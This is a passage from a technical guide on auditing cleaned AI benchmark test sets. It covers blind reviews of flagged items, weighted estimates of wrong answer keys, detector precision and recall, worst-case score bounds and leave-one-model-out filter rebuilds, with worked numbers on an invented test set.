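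A high removal rate among hard items doesn't prove harm, because question writers may also get more of the answers wrong when the questions are hard. Comparing the cleaning with random deletion doesn't prove harm either. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* reports that removing badly written questions changed model rankings more than removing questions at random did. That rules out chance, but not a difference in content or difficulty, so someone has to read the removed items to judge whether they were valid.

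### Blind audits of flagged and unflagged items

Reviewers should judge random samples of both flagged and unflagged items, mixed together so that they cannot tell which is which. They should not see any model's answers, and ideally they should answer each item themselves before seeing the key. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators, people who saw a language model's suggestions shifted their annotations strongly towards those suggestions. When the researchers scored models against these annotations, F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall) was up to 0.56 higher on some labels than when they used annotations from people working alone.

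Even a hint about difficulty could sway a reviewer, because someone who knows that every model failed a question may look harder for a fault in it. Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026) hid the models' answers from the reviewers of *ARCH-B*, which tests whether models can recognise a building across photographs and drawings. But the reviewers knew whether none, one or two of the four screening models had answered each question correctly.

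Checking only the flagged items is enough to reject a bad detector. The SMART team also considered removing MMLU questions that all its top models got wrong with high confidence, about 1.4% of the test. They read the flagged questions, found that nearly half had correct answer keys, and dropped the idea. But this check can't estimate recall, the share of faulty items that the detector flags, and it misses most of the wrong keys that give models undeserved points.

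The table shows an audit of the invented test set. Reviewers correct any wrong answer keys, and the maintainers then rescore the model on those items.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 800 | 9,200 |
| Reviewed | 200 | 400 |
| Wrong keys found | 90 (45%) | 8 (2%) |
| Estimated wrong keys in the whole group | 360 | 184 |
| Model's answers that change from wrong to right | 70 | 2 |
| Model's answers that change from right to wrong | 4 | 5 |
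| Estimated change in the model's correct answers | +264 | −69 |

Each reviewed item represents four items if it was flagged and 23 if it was not. Without these weights, the 98 wrong keys among the 600 reviewed items would give an error rate of 16%. The weighted estimate is 360 wrong keys in the flagged group and 184 in the unflagged group, or 5.4% of all 10,000 items.

The detector's precision is 45% (95% confidence interval 38% to 52%), and its recall is 360 / (360 + 184), or 66% (49% to 80%). The recall interval is wide because it depends on just eight wrong keys in the unflagged sample. Land and Bikel's results imply a recall of about 56%, which is also sensitive to the share of problems among unflagged items. If that share were 2% instead of 3%, recall would be 66%, and if it were 4%, recall would be 49%.

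The model's corrected accuracy is (8,200 + 264 − 69) / 10,000, or 84.0%. To get the interval, give each reviewed item a value of +1, 0 or −1 for its effect on the model's correct answers. The variance of these values is 0.261 in the flagged sample and 0.0174 in the unflagged one, so the standard error is

√(800² × 0.261/200 + 9,200² × 0.0174/400) ≈ 67 items

or 0.67 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 82.6% to 85.3%, and the cleaned score of 87.4% lies well above it.

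The same reviews show which valid items the deletion removed. Of the 200 flagged items, 110 had correct keys, and the model had missed 74 of those. Scaled up to the full test set, the review results imply that the detector flagged about 21% of the valid items the model misses and 2% of those it gets right. These are the two flag rates in the score formula. Splitting the sample by difficulty shows whether the deleted hard items were mostly valid, which the removal rates alone could not show. If 130 of the 200 flagged items were rated hard and only 46 of those had wrong keys, most of the deleted hard items were valid.

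Maintainers still need the audit because they cannot determine the error rate from the number of flags alone. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* points out that the share of flagged items depends on precision and recall as well as on the true error rate. In the invented test set, the detector flagged 8% of the items, but 5.4% of the keys are wrong.

*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reports an audit of this kind. CyberGym tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. A language model assessed the materials of all 1,507 tasks twice and reached the same verdict both times on 1,400. Reviewers who did not know the verdicts rechecked 90 of these, including a larger share of the tasks with suspected faults, and overturned two. The error rate is 2.2% unweighted and 0.85% weighted.

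The reviewers found no errors in a sample of 40 tasks that the model had labeled consistent. When a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is approximately three divided by the sample size. For 40 tasks, that limit is 7.5%, so as many as 85 of the 1,134 tasks labeled consistent could still have an error that the model missed.

Reviewers' mistakes matter most among unflagged items, where wrong keys are rare. If reviewers wrongly rejected 1% of the valid items in the invented sample, they would add about four false errors to the eight real ones. A second independent reviewer helps. Maintainers who use AI judges can test them on items with planted faults, as Huang and colleagues did after their panel of three judges worked poorly. Approval had to be unanimous, but two of the judges approved 99% and 92% of everything, so the third, which approved 36%, effectively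 determined the result. Every competent replacement caught all the planted faults. But planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so a perfect result is weak evidence that a judge will find a wrong key.

### Deciding when to stop reviewing

An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the reviewers fix the sample size in advance. If they look at the result after every item and stop when it seems convincing, the interval will miss the true value more often than it should. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. Reviewers can then stop whenever the interval is narrow enough.

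Their method divides the items into groups, for example by recorded label, and uses the reviews so far to predict each group's error rate. It then picks a group at random, favouring large groups with uncertain labels but leaving every group some chance, and a reviewer checks a random item from it. Each review gives a new estimate of the overall error rate:

Z = E + M / (N × π) × (result − prediction)

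E is the predicted error rate for the whole set, M is the number of unreviewed items in the group, N is the size of the set, and π is the probability of picking that group. The result is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. In the invented test set, suppose E is 5.4%, the flagged group has a 40% chance of being picked, and its predicted error rate is 45%. A wrong label then gives Z = 0.054 + 0.2 × 0.55, or 16.4%, and a correct one gives −3.6%. Single estimates vary widely, but their average is right even if the predictions are poor. Poor predictions only increase the number of reviews needed.

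To turn the estimates into an interval, the method places two bets against each possible error rate, one that the true rate is higher and one that it is lower. If a candidate rate is the true one, both bets are fair, and each has at most a 1 in 44 chance of ever growing to about 44 times its stake. The method rules out a candidate when either bet grows that much. Because there are two bets, the overall risk of ruling out the true rate is at most 4.5%.

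On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, Lin and colleagues needed a median of 603 reviews to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points. Random selection with the same kind of interval took 814, and an older sequential method took 4,021. The gain was smaller on ReImageNet, where their method took 1,394 reviews and random selection took 1,539. A fixed-size sample would have needed only about 748 there if the researchers had known the variance in advance, so being free to stop early can nearly double the number of reviews. The method also treats expert labels as correct, and a margin of 2 points is too coarse for a group in which only 2% of keys are wrong.

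### Worst-case bounds on the score

A reader who has no audit and no results on the removed items can still bound the error in the cleaned score by counting the removed items first as all failures and then as all successes. The invented model has 8,040 correct answers on the remaining items, so its score on all 10,000 would be between 80.4% and 88.4%. Its cleaned score of 87.4% is therefore at most 7 points too high for the full set, whatever the right answers to the removed items are.

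OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested GPT-4.1, because they would not run on its systems. The model scored 54.6% on the rest. In its announcement, OpenAI also gave the lower bound of 52.1%, which counts the missing tasks as failures. Counting them as successes would give an upper bound of about 56.7%. Even the lower bound is nearly 19 points above GPT-4o's 33.2%, so the omission cannot explain GPT-4.1's lead.

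The distance between the bounds equals the share of items removed. The original filter for SWE-bench Verified removed 68% of the reviewed tasks, so GPT-4o's score on all of them could be anywhere from 11% to 79%, which is too wide a range to be useful. When two models are compared, the bounds prove which is better only if the leader's lead in correct answers on the remaining items is larger than the number of removed items. In the invented test set, a model that is 200 answers ahead on the remaining items could still be behind on the full set, because 800 items were removed.

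An audit can narrow the bounds. If about 440 of the 800 deleted items were valid, restoring only those would put the hypothetical model's score between 83.4% and 88.0%, ignoring sampling error. If the model's answers to the deleted items are available, publishing them is better because readers then won't need bounds.

### Rebuilding the filter without one model

If models chose which items to remove, maintainers can leave one model out, rebuild the filter without it, and score that model on the items the new filter keeps. OpenTWBench is a good example, although its filter removes easy items rather than hard ones. Huang and colleagues wrote 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan with the help of a language model, then kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven open models answered incorrectly. The table gives the scores of six of the seven models, and its last column is calculated from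 the published question counts.

| Model | All 2,665 questions | Filter built without this model | Filter built with it | Questions only it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 17 |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 61.3% | 59.0% | 63 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 56.1% | 54.3% | 53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 97 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 74 |
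| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 52.9% | 46.9% | 191 |

Every model scored 8 to 15 points lower on the filtered questions, even when its own results weren't used to choose them. This drop comes from weaknesses the models share. Including a model's own results lowered its score by another 0.8 to 6.0 points, because the filter then also kept questions that only that model had missed. If the filter instead deleted the questions that models fail, both changes would be increases.

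Huang and colleagues compared each left-out model's score with the average score of the other models in the pool on the same questions. Mid-ability models scored within about 3 points of that average, so the researchers concluded that the filter was nearly unbiased for them. This comparison can hide the effect of a model's own vote. Llama-3.3-70B scored only 1.8 points below the average when left out, but its own vote lowered its score by 6 points.

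Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in the filtering, scored 72.0% on the full set of questions and 59.0% on the filtered set. Gemma-4-31B scored 1.9 points higher than Qwen on the full set, but the same 59.0% on the filtered set. Gemma's own vote in the filtering lowered its score by 2.3 points, which would be enough to explain the tie, but the margin of error on Qwen's score is more than 2 points, so the tie could also be due to chance.

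Leaving out one model may not be enough if a closely related model stays in. The Taiwanese pool contains two Gemma models, so a stricter test would remove both. Maintainers also need to compare more than the share of questions removed. When the SMART team rebuilt its filter with random sets of four, five or six models, it removed between about 45% and 50% of MMLU each time, against 43% with all seven. These similar totals do not show that the filter removed the same questions, or that the models running it gained no advantage.

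The comparison should also include the score before filtering, because questions that are hard for some models tend to be hard for others. In *ARCH-B*, models that had not helped to screen the questions scored 59% on questions that two of the four screening models had answered correctly, 41% on questions that one had, and 29% on questions that none had. Deleting the questions that all four screening models missed would therefore raise the other models' scores too. The model comparison for *JMedEthicBench* could not detect this kind of shared rise.

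### Correcting, accepting, setting aside or removing

Flagged items that reviewers uphold should go back into the test unchanged. For the rest, maintainers have four choices.

| Choice | Best suited to | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the key | Sound questions with one provable answer | An expert has to find the answer, and models must answer again if the wording changes | The new key is wrong too |
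| Accept several answers | Ambiguous items | Reviewers have to judge every plausible answer, not only those that models gave | A generous list gives credit for wrong answers |
| Report separately | Items that reviewers cannot decide | Little expert time, but two scores for every model | Readers look only at the main score, which may be as inflated as after deletion |
| Remove | Items that nobody can repair, such as those with a lost figure | Almost nothing | Valid hard items disappear, and the mix of topics changes |

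Correction is most worth the effort when an item is hard and its fault is small. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tests in which models turn questions into database queries, where correcting the questions and reference queries changed the ranking of methods. Ding and Wu match the repair to the fault. They would rewrite a misleading task description, and replace a supposedly fixed program that still contains the vulnerability with a version that fixes it. The new version may include unrelated changes, so they recommend testing the repaired task with some inputs that should pass and some that should fail. They would rebuild or remove a task only if nobody can establish what it was meant to test.

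Each item in a separate subset needs a recorded reason, or the subset becomes a place to put anything inconvenient. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), on errors in data collected from scientific papers, recommends holding an undecided value with a stated type of reason. For a test set, a later reviewer would then know whether the item needs a specialist, a missing source or a second opinion. *HLE-Verified* has 689 such items, more than a quarter of the original test, so its main score provides little information about them.

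Maintainers can often review all the flagged items before choosing. In the invented test set, the audit has covered 200 of the 800. At ten minutes each, the other 600 would take 100 hours, and the maintainers could then restore about 440 valid items.

### What a cleaned test set should publish

The number of items scored can differ between reports on the same test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that Epoch used 484 of the 500 tasks, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Other maintainers publish more than a count. Huang and colleagues released a list of the 2,180 exam questions they withdrew after publication because the text lacked a figure or other material. Parikh and García del Castillo y López promise fixed versions of *ARCH-B*, with a changelog for every correction or removal.

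The date of a filter also matters. Huang and colleagues froze their pool of models on August 24, 2026, when those models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the filtered questions. On the public leaderboard, 22 of the 108 models had scored above that range by October 14, and the best had reached 91.6%.

A cleaned test set should come with these figures:

- the number of items before and after cleaning, and how many the maintainers corrected, gave extra answers, set aside or removed, with an identifier and a reason for each;
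- removal rates by difficulty, topic, recorded answer and, where relevant, group of people, using categories fixed before the cleaning;
- the detector's precision and recall, with confidence intervals, the size of both samples and a note of what the reviewers could see;
- every model's score on the original set, the cleaned set and the removed items, and its corrected accuracy from the audit;
- lower and upper bounds for any model without results on the removed items;
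- the names of the models that ran the filter, the date they ran it, and the score of each when the filter is rebuilt without it.
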